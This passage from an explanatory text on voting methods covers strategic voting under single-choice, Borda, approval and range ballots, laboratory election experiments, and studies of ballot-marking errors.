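Which voters desert their favourite depends on which two options they expect to lead. If the villagers expect a race between A and B, the 35 C-first voters should switch to B, who wins by 60 to 40. If they expect a race between B and C, the 40 A-first voters should switch to B, who wins by 65 to 35. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, because the option expected to come last gets no votes. *Voter coordination in elections* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2023) shows that in a large three-candidate election, almost any set of preferences allows any two candidates to become the only serious contenders. This is a version of Duverger's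 law, which links single-choice voting to contests between two parties.

Strategic voting therefore keeps A, the Condorcet loser, from winning any of these two-way races, but it can still elect C, even though 65 of the 100 villagers prefer B to C. Conitzer and Walsh describe a more extreme case, in which an option that most people like loses because nobody realises that the others like it too.

Voters who don't desert a trailing candidate can end up with a winner they like less. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, recalls the 2000 presidential election in Florida. George W. Bush beat Al Gore there by 537 votes, while 97,421 people voted for Ralph Nader. If about one in 180 of Nader's voters had switched to Gore, Gore would have won the state. Many people said afterwards that Nader's voters had acted irrationally, though this assumes that they cared only about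 who won.

### Borda ballots: burying a rival

Under the Borda count, voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, a tactic called burying. Suppose 60 villagers rank A>B>C and 40 rank B>A>C, so everyone ranks C last.

| How the villagers vote | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 160 | 140 | 0 | A |
| The 40 B-first voters put A last | 120 | 140 | 40 | B |
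| The 60 A-first voters also put B last | 120 | 80 | 100 | A |

Only 21 of the B-first voters need to bury A to elect B, by 140 points to 139, because each one takes a point from A. The A-first voters can undo this by burying B, but if everyone on both sides buries the rival option, C comes within 20 points of winning, even though all 100 villagers like it least. In a village split 50 to 50, the same tactics would give all three options 100 points, and one more villager who honestly ranked C first would then elect C.

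Burying is therefore risky when both sides do it, and sometimes it can't work at all. In the 40/35/25 village, B wins the Borda count when everyone votes honestly. If all the A-first voters bury B, they elect C, their last choice. If all the C-first voters bury B instead, they elect A, their last choice. Neither group can elect its favourite by having only some of its voters bury B.

The modified Borda count removes the advantage of leaving options blank but not that of burying a rival. A voter whose first choice is B can still put B two points ahead of A by ranking C second.

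### Approval ballots: choosing where to stop

Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, worked out which approval ballots a rational voter might use. They ruled out any ballot if another would do at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. An approval ballot survives this test only if it includes all of the voter's favourites and none of the options they like least. Someone who ranks A>B>C has two such ballots, A alone or A and B, and both are honest. An approval voter never needs to leave out a favourite, but on a single-choice ballot this voter may do best by voting for B instead of A, since a vote for either survives the test.

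On an approval ballot with three options, a strategic voter chooses between two honest ballots. For example, the B-first voters in the 40/35/25 village can keep A from winning by ticking C as well as B.

With four or more options, a voter's best approval ballot may have a gap, meaning that it skips an option the voter likes better than one it ticks. Suppose a village is choosing between two designs for a library and two for a car park. Everyone else cares only about which kind of building they get, so they tick both designs of one kind. One villager ranks the first library highest, then the second library, the first car park and the second car park. Their best ballot is probably the first library and the first car park, since it breaks the tie in favour of the design they prefer whichever building wins. Electowiki's rule that voters never have a reason to skip an option they like better therefore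 holds for three options but can fail for four. Weber shows that a gap makes sense only if the voter has rather special expectations about which races will be close. A gap never helps if, for any two options, the ratio of their chances of being in a close race is the same against every other rival.

Brams and Fishburn also compared approval voting with every other rule that differs only in how many options a voter may mark. If every voter divides the options into two groups and is indifferent within each, approval voting gives each voter one best ballot and elects a Condorcet winner. No other rule in the comparison always does this. If voters have three levels of preference, approval voting is the only rule whose undominated ballots are always sincere. With four or more levels, none of the rules has that property. The comparison leaves out ranked and scored ballots, so it does not show that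 approval voting resists strategy better than the Borda count.

### The leader rule

Laslier's paper, published in revised form as *The Leader Rule* (2009), shows how a strategic voter in a large electorate should choose an approval line. The voter needs to guess only which option will come first and which second:

- Approve every option you like better than the expected leader.
- Approve the leader too if you prefer it to the expected runner-up.
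- Approve nothing else.

The reason is that, for any option other than the leader, the most likely near-tie is with the leader. As the electorate grows, that tie becomes overwhelmingly more likely than any other involving the same option, including three-way ties. The voter can therefore judge each other option against the leader, and the leader against the runner-up, which always produces a ballot without gaps.

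Suppose the villagers in the 40/35/25 example wrongly expect C to lead and A to come second. They follow the rule when voting in a poll, see the totals, and expect the same totals in the next poll.

| Expected leader, runner-up | A-first voters approve | C-first voters approve | B-first voters approve | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A | A and B | C | B and C | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| B, C | A and B | C | B | 40 | 65 | 35 |
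| B, A | A | C and B | B | 40 | 60 | 35 |

In the last row, B leads and A is second, as the villagers expected, so nobody has a reason to change their ballot. B's total of 60 is its support in a two-way vote against A, while A's 40 and C's 35 are their support in two-way votes against B.

Laslier proved that this happens in general when the electorate is large and no voter is indifferent between two options. The proof also assumes that each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, which makes the result uncertain, and that there is a Condorcet winner with a single strongest rival in the two-way votes. Under these conditions, the election has only one stable outcome, in which the Condorcet winner wins.

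If there is no Condorcet winner, no outcome without ties can be stable under approval voting. Whichever option leads the polls, more than half of the voters prefer some other option to it, and they will all approve that option.

The guarantee also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Durand and colleagues assume instead that the number of voters is random. The vote totals of options that share many supporters then tend to rise and fall together, and the most likely near-tie may not be between the top two. In this model a Condorcet winner always wins in at least one stable outcome. It may lose in others, but these seem to be very rare. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of preferences at random and looked for one kind of stable outcome where the Condorcet winner loses, in which no voter's choice depends on how strong their preferences are. They found it in only 0.1 per cent of the cases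 with a Condorcet winner.

They also simulated campaigns in which some voters adjusted their ballots after each of a series of polls. When a Condorcet winner existed, it won 99.96 per cent of the time with approval ballots and 66.1 per cent with single-choice ballots. The single-choice figure is partly due to the first poll being drawn at random, without regard to what voters wanted. Real polls usually reflect opinion to some degree, so real single-choice voters would probably settle on the wrong pair of contenders less often.

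### Range ballots: exaggerating the scores

On a range ballot, the strategic vote is to use only the top and bottom scores. In an electorate of thousands, two options are about as likely to be one point apart as four points apart, so each extra point a voter gives an option has about the same chance of changing the result. A strategic voter therefore gives an option the top score if the first point is worth giving, and the bottom score otherwise.

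Comparing whole ballots leads to the same conclusion. A ballot scoring A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0 is halfway between 4, 4, 0 and 4, 0, 0, which are both approval ballots with 4 in place of a tick. In a large electorate, the expected benefit of the middle ballot is the average of the expected benefits of the other two, so it can never exceed the better of them.

Nuñez and Laslier (2014) prove a general version in *Preference intensity representation*. They call a ballot extremal if it is neither equivalent to abstaining nor a mixture of other available ballots. Two rules that add up points are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from the size of the points. Approval and range voting meet this condition, however many scores the range ballot offers. So does combined approval voting, because a neutral mark lies halfway between approving and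 disapproving.

Among purely strategic voters, the length of the scale and the use of negative numbers wouldn't matter. Both changed how people marked their ballots in the French experiments, but those participants had no reason to exaggerate because their experimental ballots didn't affect any outcome.

A few voters who exaggerate can outweigh a larger number who don't. In the range example that C wins by 15 points, six A-first voters could elect B by raising B's score from 1 to 4. It would take 16 of them if they raised it only to 2. If everyone exaggerated, with C as the expected leader and B as the runner-up, the totals would be 160 for A, 260 for B and 140 for C, which is four times the approval totals of 40, 65 and 35.

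In a small group, by contrast, an honest middle score can be the best vote. Suppose a committee member prefers A to B and B to C, and gives A 4 and C 0. The other members' scores may add up to 10 for A, 11 for B and 3 for C, or to 3 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. Giving B a 0 would elect A in the first case but C in the second, and giving B a 4 would elect B in both. Giving B a 2 would elect A in the first case, by 14 to 13, and B in the second, by 11 to 10, so the middle score is best. Nuñez and Laslier's equivalence result does not hold for small electorates, and their earlier working paper, *Overstating* (2010), also found that voters in them need not exaggerate.

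### Niemi's objection to approval voting

Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, argued that the best results for approval voting depend on voters dividing the options into two groups, an assumption he called "contrived and empirically unlikely". The Orsay data support this, since most voters there used four or more grades. Niemi also argued that having several honest ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically", because honesty alone doesn't tell them which to choose. He showed that strategic approval voting can fail to elect the Condorcet winner.

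Brams and Fishburn replied in the same journal the following year (1985). Laslier thought the dispute had stalled because so little was known about what equilibrium strategic approval voting would reach. His result answers much of the objection for large electorates. The strategic ballot is honest and requires only a guess about which two candidates will lead, and strategic voting elects the Condorcet winner under his conditions.

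Part of the disagreement is about the word "strategic". Lehtinen explains in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* that people who reserve the word for ballots with gaps can say that approval voting makes strategy unnecessary, because such ballots are extremely rare. Niemi argued that even a sincere ballot can take a good deal of thought.

Niemi's argument still applies to what a tick means. In the leader-rule table, the C-first voters approve B when they fear A, but not when B's main rival is C, even though their opinion of B is the same in both polls. This also weakens the defence that Brams, Fishburn and Merrill gave against the charge of indeterminacy, that approvals carry information about how strongly voters feel. Under the leader rule, a ballot depends only on the voter's ranking and the expected order of the top two. If everyone followed it, the result in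 the 40/35/25 village would no longer be indeterminate, but the ticks would carry no information about how strongly anyone felt.

### Voting equilibria

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, call the self-confirming outcomes described above voting equilibria. In a voting equilibrium, voters cast the ballots that serve them best given their beliefs about which options are likely to be in a close race, and the result confirms those beliefs. Myerson and Weber proved that at least one equilibrium always exists. There may be several, and polls, past results or campaigning about who has a chance can influence which one a group reaches.

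Weber describes the equilibria for a divided majority. In a village of 100 people, such a majority could be 30 who value the library at 10 and the park at 9, and 30 who value the park at 10 and the library at 9. All 60 value the car park at 0, while the other 40 value it at 10 and the library and park at 0.

| Ballot | What happens in equilibrium | Library | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
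| Single-choice | The 60 unite behind the library | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Single-choice | The 60 unite behind the park | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Single-choice | The 60 split between their favourites | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Approval | All 60 approve the library, and park supporters also approve the park | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Approval | All 60 approve the park, and library supporters also approve the library | 30 | 60 | 40 |
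| Approval | A third of the 60 approve both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Borda | A third of the 60 rank the car park second | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The split under single-choice voting can persist because the library and the park are tied. Their supporters can't tell which one to abandon, so everyone votes for their favourite and the car park wins. This result can't be stable under approval voting, because all 60 library and park supporters would tick both options if the car park were clearly ahead. Approval voting still has two equilibria with clear winners here. Laslier's conditions don't hold, because the 40 car park supporters are indifferent between the library and the park, so neither beats the other head to head.

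Under Borda, the majority's strategic votes can help the car park. If the car park seemed unable to win, library supporters would rank it second to hurt the park, and park supporters would rank it second to hurt the library. The car park would gain points until it could win again. Weber finds that this tactic stops spreading when a close race between the library and the park is 28 times as likely as one between the car park and either of them. All three options then have about the same total, and any of them could win.

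Laboratory elections can test these results, because researchers can pay participants according to the same values. With single-choice ballots, the car park should win often when participants have nothing to coordinate on, and less often once a poll or an earlier result favours one of the other two options. With approval ballots, it should win only in close races. With Borda ballots, close three-way races should be common, and some participants should rank the car park second even though it is worth nothing to them.

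## Strategic voting in laboratory elections

Researchers set what each participant in a laboratory election earns from each result, so they can count the strategic ballots. A participant who would earn $1.60 from one option and $1.20 from another, but marks the second, has apparently voted strategically. The participant may instead have made a mistake or cared about something besides the money, so researchers usually check whether the ballot could have increased the participant's earnings, given how the others were likely to vote.

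### A majority split between two options

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, tested the case of the divided majority. Myerson and Weber, who developed the theory of voting equilibria, were on the team. The 168 participants, students at the University of Iowa, voted in groups of 14 on three options named after colours. Everyone saw the same table of earnings:

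| Voters | If Orange wins | If Green wins | If Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue is the Condorcet loser, since eight of the 14 voters prefer either rival to it, but if everyone votes honestly on a single-choice ballot, Blue wins with six votes to four for each rival. Each group voted eight times in a row and saw the totals each time. The researchers then shuffled the groups, and every participant voted in 24 elections in total. Each session used one ballot format, and in half of the sessions a non-binding poll in the same format came before every election.

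| Ballot | Blue's share of wins, no polls | Blue's share of wins, with polls | Average vote shares of first, second and third place, no polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-choice | 26% | 20% | 52%, 38%, 10% |
| Approval | 19% | 15% | 38%, 33%, 29% |
| Borda | 10% | 11% | 39%, 33%, 28% |

A tie for first place counts as a fraction of a win. Blue won most often with single-choice ballots, as Borda feared, but the evidence for a difference between the formats is weak (p = 0.10 across all three, and 0.06 for single-choice against the other two). Each cell in the two middle columns comes from a single group of 28 people.

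The vote shares differ much more clearly. Single-choice voters soon concentrated on two options, usually Blue and whichever of Orange and Green had done better before. Only 14 of the 96 single-choice elections did not fit this pattern, three of them in the second half of a series. Polls helped by showing the majority which option to unite behind. Orange or Green led the other in 44 of the 48 polls, and the leader won or tied in all but three of the elections that followed. Orange and Green were level in the other four polls, and Blue then won three of those elections and tied for first in the fourth.

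The order of options on the ballot can also help a majority coordinate on one of them. In an earlier experiment on single-choice voting, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) found that the winner was usually the majority option listed first (*An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*).

Blue's supporters tried to undo this coordination. In the fifth election of one single-choice series, several of them voted for Orange, which had been trailing badly. This encouraged some Orange supporters who had been voting for Green to return to Orange. Blue tied for first place in the next two elections.

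With approval and Borda ballots, the equilibrium in which all three options tie requires a specific share of the majority to vote strategically. On approval ballots, each option gets six votes if half of the majority approve both Orange and Green. On honest Borda ballots, Orange and Green get 15 points each and Blue gets 12, if Blue's supporters divide their second places evenly. All three get 14 if a quarter of the majority bury their rival by ranking Blue second. Without polls, majority voters approved both options on 46 per cent of their approval ballots and ranked Blue second on 19 per cent of their Borda ballots. With polls, the shares were 37 and 14 per cent. Blue was therefore often close to winning, but never won by more than one vote under either format.

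Approval and Borda polls predicted the election that followed poorly. If Blue looks weak in a Borda poll, other voters feel safe ranking it above their rivals' options to push those options down, so Blue's supporters gain by hiding their strength. They abstained from more than two-thirds of the Borda polls. The leader went on to win or tie in only 18 of the 42 Borda polls that had one.

### When a compromise is available

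Orange and Green are equally good for the majority as a whole, so this experiment can show whether a format stops the worst option from winning, but not whether it elects the best one. *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016) added a compromise option. Groups of seven voted on four options. Two voters favoured one option, three another and two a third. Everyone earned 100 points if their favourite won, 80 for the compromise, and 60 or 40 for the others, with 100 points worth €0.60. The option favoured by three voters was worth only 40 points to the other four, which made it the Condorcet loser. The compromise was the Condorcet winner, although it was nobody's first choice.

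The 336 participants each voted 24 times, in three series of eight, and saw the results after each vote. Half of them saw everyone's earnings table, while the other half saw only their own. The share of elections each option won was:

| Ballot | What voters knew | Compromise | Condorcet loser | Either of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-choice | Everyone's earnings | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| Single-choice | Only their own | 9% | 47% | 44% |
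| Approval | Everyone's earnings | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| Approval | Only their own | 62% | 24% | 13% |
| Borda | Everyone's earnings | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| Borda | Only their own | 72% | 9% | 19% |

When voters knew only their own earnings, single-choice ballots did not show that everyone found the compromise candidate acceptable. It was nobody's favourite, so at first nobody voted for it. The majority eventually learned to unite against the Condorcet loser, but mostly behind one of their two favourites. Only about a tenth of their votes went to the compromise, compared with well over half when they had seen the full earnings table. On approval and Borda ballots, second choices appeared in the first result.

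Single-choice groups learned to elect the compromise more often under both conditions, but they caught up with approval and Borda groups only when voters saw the full table. In the last election of the last series, the compromise won 75 per cent of the time in single-choice groups that saw the table, 79 per cent in approval groups and 85 per cent in Borda groups. When voters knew only their own earnings, it won 38 per cent of the final single-choice elections, while approval and Borda groups elected it in 69 and 85 per cent of the elections that closed each series. Tyszler and Schram, in *Information and Strategic Voting*, also found that the amount of strategic voting on single-choice ballots depended on voters' information. Their elections had three options, and majorities could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

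Borda ballots produced near-ties in the Iowa experiments run by Forsythe's team and clear winners in Granic's seven-person groups. Voters' payoffs explain much of the difference. In Iowa, honest ballots gave Orange and Green equal scores. In Granic's groups, honest ballots give the compromise candidate 14 points and its nearest rival 11, so a little burying (ranking a strong rival below its true place) would not change the winner.

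### Burying a rival in a Borda vote

Fewer than half of the Borda ballots in the seven-person groups were honest (42 per cent when voters saw all the earnings and 47 per cent when they didn't). In 22 to 24 per cent, voters ranked their favourite first but moved their least-liked option off the bottom, usually to push a rival down. In another 19 to 25 per cent, they ranked their favourite second, nearly always behind the compromise. These two kinds of dishonest ballot had opposing effects, which helps explain why the compromise kept winning. Sixty of the 112 Borda participants used both, depending on how earlier elections had gone.

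Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied when a voter who could gain from burying would do so. They divided 144 people in Bonn into committees of three, in which each member gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in an order of their choice. One member preferred *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* and knew the others' preferences. The other two preferred *b* > *a* > *c* > *d* and *c* > *b* > *a* > *d*, and each knew only their own preferences.

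| The informed member's ballot | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* (honest) | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | *b* |
| *a* > *d* > *c* > *b* (burying *b*) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 | *a* |
| *b* > *a* > *c* > *d* (securing *b*) | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 | *b* |

Burying *b* would earn the informed member 14 units instead of 9, a gain of €1.50. But the winning margin would be a single point. If the second member swapped *a* and *c*, *c* would win and the informed member would get only 3 units.

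In two versions of the experiment, informed members voted at the same time as the others, and only 11 and 17 per cent cast a ballot that would have elected *a* against honest opponents. In two further versions, they saw the others' ballots before voting, and 50 and 52 per cent of those who could improve the result did so. Knowing the others' preferences was evidently not enough to make most informed members vote strategically. Of those who voted without seeing the others' ballots, 47 per cent put *b* first, either to protect their second-best result or, in a few cases, because they copied the others' combined ranking in full. Many said they wanted to avoid *c* or *d*.

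Kube and Puppe treat the figure of about half as an upper limit on manipulation, because real elections are more complicated and voters less practised. That limit may be too low, because their participants voted only three times each and didn't learn any results until the end, so they had little chance to improve. The Borda voters in the seven-person groups didn't see anyone's ballot either, but they buried more often than Kube and Puppe's blind voters. They had 24 elections to learn from, but they also had different payoffs, so practice may not fully explain the difference.

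### How much calculation voters can manage

Burying is easy to think of, but a voter also has to consider whether others will do it. Economists describe this with **level-k reasoning**. A level-0 voter doesn't think about what others will do, a level-1 voter casts the best ballot against level-0 voters, a level-2 voter does the same against level-1 voters, and so on. Suppose level-0 voters are honest in the village where 60 people rank A>B>C and 40 rank B>A>C. At level 1, the 40 bury A to elect B. At level 2, the 60 expect this and bury B in response.

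Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, applied this model to single-choice, approval and Borda elections and found that voters behaved significantly differently in each. Single-choice voting produced the most best responses and the most honest ballots, and Borda produced the fewest of both. A ballot can be both because a voter's best response is often to vote honestly.

In the Iowa elections, by contrast, 72 to 76 per cent of the majority's Borda ballots were honest, compared with 60 to 62 per cent of its single-choice ballots. A divided majority can win a single-choice vote only if some of its members vote for someone other than their favourite, so the payoffs encouraged dishonest voting. How honestly people vote in an experiment therefore depends heavily on the preferences the researchers assign, and a ranking of formats by honesty in one set-up may not hold in another.

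Voters have to calculate more under some counting rules than others. *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) analysed laboratory sessions in Paris, Lille and Montreal. Five candidates had positions along a line, and participants earned more the closer the winner was to their own position. The 734 participants voted in groups of 21 or 63, with four elections in a row under each rule. The centrist, who was the Condorcet winner, won 49 per cent of single-choice elections, 54 per cent of two-round elections, 79 per cent of approval elections and none of the instant run-offs.

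Honest rankings are enough to produce the instant run-off result. Only the voters at positions 9, 10 and 11 are closest to the centrist, while those at 8 and 12 are equally close to the centrist and a neighbouring moderate. Once the two extreme candidates are out, each moderate has at least eight first places and the centrist has at most five, so the centrist is eliminated next. The approval figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only 24 elections in six sessions, and the voters had always taken part in eight elections under other rules first, which gave them plenty of practice.

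Blais and colleagues compared each participant's vote with the ballot that would have earned that participant the most, assuming the participant correctly foresaw the other votes apart from a small chance of error. This model predicted single-choice and approval ballots very well but did poorly for the first round of a two-round election. There, a voter who is sure that a favourite will reach the second round may do best to vote for a weak opponent whom the favourite would beat. Participants relied on simpler rules of thumb instead, and in instant run-offs they mostly ranked the candidates honestly.

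Campaigners for instant run-offs often cite as an advantage that voters can safely rank honestly or will find it too hard to do anything else. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, tested this claim on 104 people in Quebec City and Montreal. Each participant voted alongside three computerised voters whose rankings were already on the screen, so participants could calculate their best vote without guessing how others would vote. A win for the participant's favourite was worth 40 dollars, the second choice 30, the third 20 and, when there were four options, the last 10. Everyone faced six situations twice under instant run-off and twice under Borda. Both rules use the same ranked ballot, so differences in behaviour come from how the ballots are counted.

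On the first attempt, 35 per cent of instant run-off ballots were the best available, compared with 49 per cent of Borda ballots. Instant run-off, the harder rule, reduced strategic voting but hardly increased honesty, since 20 per cent of its ballots were honest rankings, compared with 19 per cent of Borda ballots. Participants swapped their top two options on 38 per cent of instant run-off ballots and 28 per cent of Borda ballots.

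In one situation, two of the computerised voters ranked B>A>C and one ranked C>A>B, while the participant preferred A to B and B to C. In an instant run-off, an honest ballot gives A a one-in-four chance of winning and otherwise elects B. Ranking B first elects B for certain, yet 57 per cent of participants did so, giving up a chance to earn ten more dollars without risking a worse result. With Borda, an honest ballot ties A and B, and ranking B last elects A outright. Forty-eight per cent of participants ranked B last, close to the share who buried a rival in Bonn when they could see the other votes.

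Participants who cast the best ballot in the instant run-offs may often have done so by luck. They cast the same rankings 34 per cent of the time when those rankings were not the best choice, almost as often as when they were. The corresponding figure for Borda was 20 per cent. Dellis and Kröger also calculated that participants would have earned more in the instant run-offs if they had cast their Borda ballots instead. These findings seem to conflict with the honest rankings in the line experiment, but Dellis and Kröger point out that participants there reversed one pair of candidates on average, which would fit the habit of swapping the top two.

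### Fair options and selfish ones

People who vote strategically in these experiments are usually trying to raise their own earnings. The three experiments in *Voting for Compromises* gave participants a reason to consider other people's earnings too. Each of three equally large groups had a selfish option that paid its members 95 and everyone else 45 or 55. An equal option paid everyone 65, and an efficient option paid more in total but unequally, for example 90, 80 and 40 to the three groups. Participants saw the full payoff table but learned no results until the end, when the researchers paid each electorate for one round chosen at random. Electorates had six people in the laboratory and 30 or 1,200 online.

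If everyone in that version votes honestly based on their own earnings, the three selfish options tie on single-choice ballots and the equal option wins under Borda. On approval ballots, the efficient option wins if everyone approves two options, and the equal option wins if everyone approves three.

Single-choice ballots often elected a selfish option, while Borda consistently favoured the equal one. Approval voting favoured the efficient option when it was better than the equal split for two of the three groups, but the equal option when only one group gained. The results from the six-person groups held up in the electorates of 1,200, which is unusually good evidence that they don't depend on small groups. The finding that run-off systems produced even more selfish winners is weaker, because nobody voted under those systems. The researchers worked out the winners from preferences that participants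 reported afterwards.

Fair and efficient options also won more often than they would have if participants had voted honestly for their own earnings. Participants could have cared about fairness, or they could have given up on their own favourite and settled on an option everyone could accept, and either motive would lead to the same ballot. Kube and Puppe tested for a concern with equality by moving the equal payout from the informed member's first choice to the second, which made no detectable difference to how often people buried.

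More recent work suggests that voters consider more than payoffs. In *The framing of elections*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra (2025) had 144 people in Spain vote in groups of six on four options, one of which paid everyone the same. The instructions called half of the groups "cooperators" and the other half "competitors". Everything else was identical. Each person voted six times on single-choice ballots and six times on approval ballots, without seeing any results.

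The label changed which option won on single-choice ballots. In one version of the payoffs, the equal option won about 81 per cent of elections among "cooperators" and 56 per cent among "competitors", according to the regression estimates. In the other version, the figures were 19 and 6 per cent. With approval ballots, it won about 97 per cent in the first version and 14 per cent in the second, whichever label the voters had. The change came mainly from participants whose selfish option also had the highest total payoff, so they could tell themselves that it was best for everyone. Each figure is based on 36 elections by 12 groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite their earlier experiments, in which time pressure, or describing payoffs as losses, also affected single-choice voting more than approval voting.

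### What small groups and assigned payoffs leave out

If one word in the instructions can change the winner, researchers do not fully control what participants want. A "competitor" who votes for the option with equal payoffs may seem to be voting strategically, because another option pays them more, when they sincerely prefer the fair outcome. This problem is smallest in the experiment with computerised voters, because those voters earn nothing and participants have nobody to be fair to.

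One ballot is also more likely to change the winner in a group of six or 14 than in an electorate of thousands. Between 14 and 35 per cent of the elections in the seven-person groups ended in a tie, depending on the format and the information available. Voters in a large election have less reason to vote strategically because their chance of changing the result is tiny. Small groups that vote repeatedly can also coordinate in ways that a city could not. Two of the single-choice groups in Iowa settled into electing Orange and Green in alternate rounds.

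Assigned payoffs also spare participants from deciding how much they like each option, which real voters have to do. Most participants saw a table of what everybody else would earn. Groups using single-choice ballots failed to choose the compromise without that table, which shows how much such knowledge can matter. The laboratory is an especially easy test for approval voting, because a participant can use arithmetic to draw the line for approval between 80 and 60 points, while a villager has to decide whether a car park is acceptable.

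None of these experiments used a range ballot, so they did not test whether paid voters would use only the top and bottom scores, as the theory of large elections predicts.

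## Mistakes, effort and ease of use

A claim that voters "understand" a ballot can mean that they mark it without errors, finish it quickly, call it easy, or know how officials will count their marks. A voter can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a villager might rank the library, the park and the car park in ten seconds without errors and call the ballot easy, but believe that the option with the most first places will win, when officials will add up Borda points.

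Few studies measure more than two of the four. Maloy and Ward (2021), in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*, counted marking errors. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* reports how long participants took, how easy they found the task and whether they remembered their own votes. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* compares ease ratings from people who had used every format. Bourgeois-Gironde and Ferreira (2023), in *The expressive power of voting rules*, asked people how complex a ballot was, but their software prevented marking errors. Very few researchers have tested whether voters know how their marks are counted.

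Voters' ratings of how easy a ballot is to use can't replace error counts. Ballots are secret, so someone may cast an invalid ballot and then tell a pollster that they understood it, as the New America think-tank report *The Voting Experience* points out.

### When an error voids the ballot

Suppose a villager likes the library and the park equally and gives both the top mark. Whether this is an error, and whether the ballot still counts, depends on the ballot format.

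| Ballot | The villager's marks | Breaks the instructions? | What officials can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-choice | Crosses beside both | Yes | Nothing |
| Approval | Ticks beside both | No | Both ticks |
| Range (0 to 4) | A 4 for both | No | Both scores |
| Ranking, instant run-off | Both ranked first | Yes | Nothing, in most American cities that use it |
| Ranking, Borda count | Both ranked first | Yes | 1.5 points each, if the rules let options share places |

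A single-choice ballot records only one choice, so any marking error, such as a second cross, voids the whole ballot. On a range ballot, officials read each option's score separately, so a villager who gives the library both a 3 and a 4 loses only that score. An approval ballot leaves little room for error because every set of ticks is valid.

Rankings are easier to spoil than scores because each place depends on the others. If two options share a lower place, an instant run-off can still count the voter's first choice, but if they share first place, there is no single first choice to count. Cities in Minnesota skip the duplicated rank and use the next one that names a single candidate, so the same ballot can be void in one American city and valid in another.

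### An online vote for president

Maloy and Ward ran their experiment in the ten days before 3 March 2020, when 14 American states held presidential primaries. About 6,290 adults in Colorado, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia voted online in an imaginary election with candidates from several parties. Each person was randomly assigned a single-choice, ranking or grading ballot, with about 2,100 people per group. The grading ballot was a range ballot with school grades, from A (4 points) to F (0).

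A second random draw decided how many candidates each person saw. Some saw six: Donald Trump, William Weld, Joe Biden, Mike Bloomberg, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Others saw the same six plus a Green and a Libertarian. The software let people fill in the ballot incorrectly, as they could on paper.

Maloy and Ward counted both mismarked and void ballots. A ranking ballot was void if two candidates shared the highest rank used. A grading ballot was void if every candidate had two grades, or if all candidates had the same grade. Giving every candidate the same grade follows the instructions, but it can't help anyone win. Counting these ballots as void makes the grading ballot look worse than a strict count of errors would.

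They left out blank ballots and did not count a partial ranking as an error, although most Australian elections with ranked ballots void a ballot that is only partly ranked.

Their regressions compare the odds of an error, meaning the chance of making one divided by the chance of not making one. Compared with the single-choice ballot, ranking multiplied the odds of at least one error by about 2.4, and grading by about 1.4. Neither raised the odds of a void ballot. Ranking multiplied those odds by about 0.9, which is indistinguishable from no difference, and grading by 0.8, where the evidence of a reduction is weak (p < 0.10). Most mistakes on these longer ballots left at least part of the ballot countable.

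With eight candidates, the chance of mismarking was 11 percentage points higher on the ranking ballot than on the single-choice ballot. With six, the gap was much smaller. This is partly because the survey software offered only six ranks, even when the list had eight names. Respondents who wanted to show that they disliked several candidates may have ranked them all sixth, which breaks the instructions but leaves the first five ranks intact. Some American cities also cap the number of ranks because of their voting machines, so the problem can occur in real elections. But the 11-point gap doesn't measure mismarking on a ballot with a rank for every candidate.

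The length of the candidate list had little effect on how many ballots were void. With eight candidates, single-choice ballots were void more often than rankings, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07).

Older respondents made fewer errors. In the comparison of ranking with single-choice ballots, a person 30 years older than another had a little under 60 per cent of the younger person's odds of mismarking a ballot and about half the odds of casting a void one. This is the opposite of what one would expect from surveys in which older Americans report a poorer understanding of ranked ballots, although Maloy and Ward call the findings consistent. Older people may be more careful with a ballot they feel unsure about, or younger members of a paid online panel may click faster.

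Black respondents were more likely than others to mismark ranking and grading ballots, but not to void them. Asian respondents were also more likely to mismark both types, and there was weaker evidence that they voided more ballots.

The experiment probably overstates how many errors voters would make in an established system, because respondents had a two-sentence description of their ballot, no campaign or practice beforehand, and nothing at stake. The experiment also did not test approval ballots or the Borda count, although people should make much the same errors while ranking however officials count the ranks.

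### Errors at real elections

Changes in real elections are smaller, and they are harder to interpret because other things change at the same time. When Scotland moved its council elections to ranked ballots in 2007, the share of rejected votes rose from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. The reform also replaced single-seat wards with wards that elect several councillors, so the increase can't be attributed to ranking alone. In San Francisco, the first ranked elections had slightly fewer uncounted votes than the single-choice elections before them. In Minneapolis, the rate stayed about the same. Maloy and Ward, who collect these figures, suggest that publicity and practice may remove many of the errors people make when they first rank candidates.

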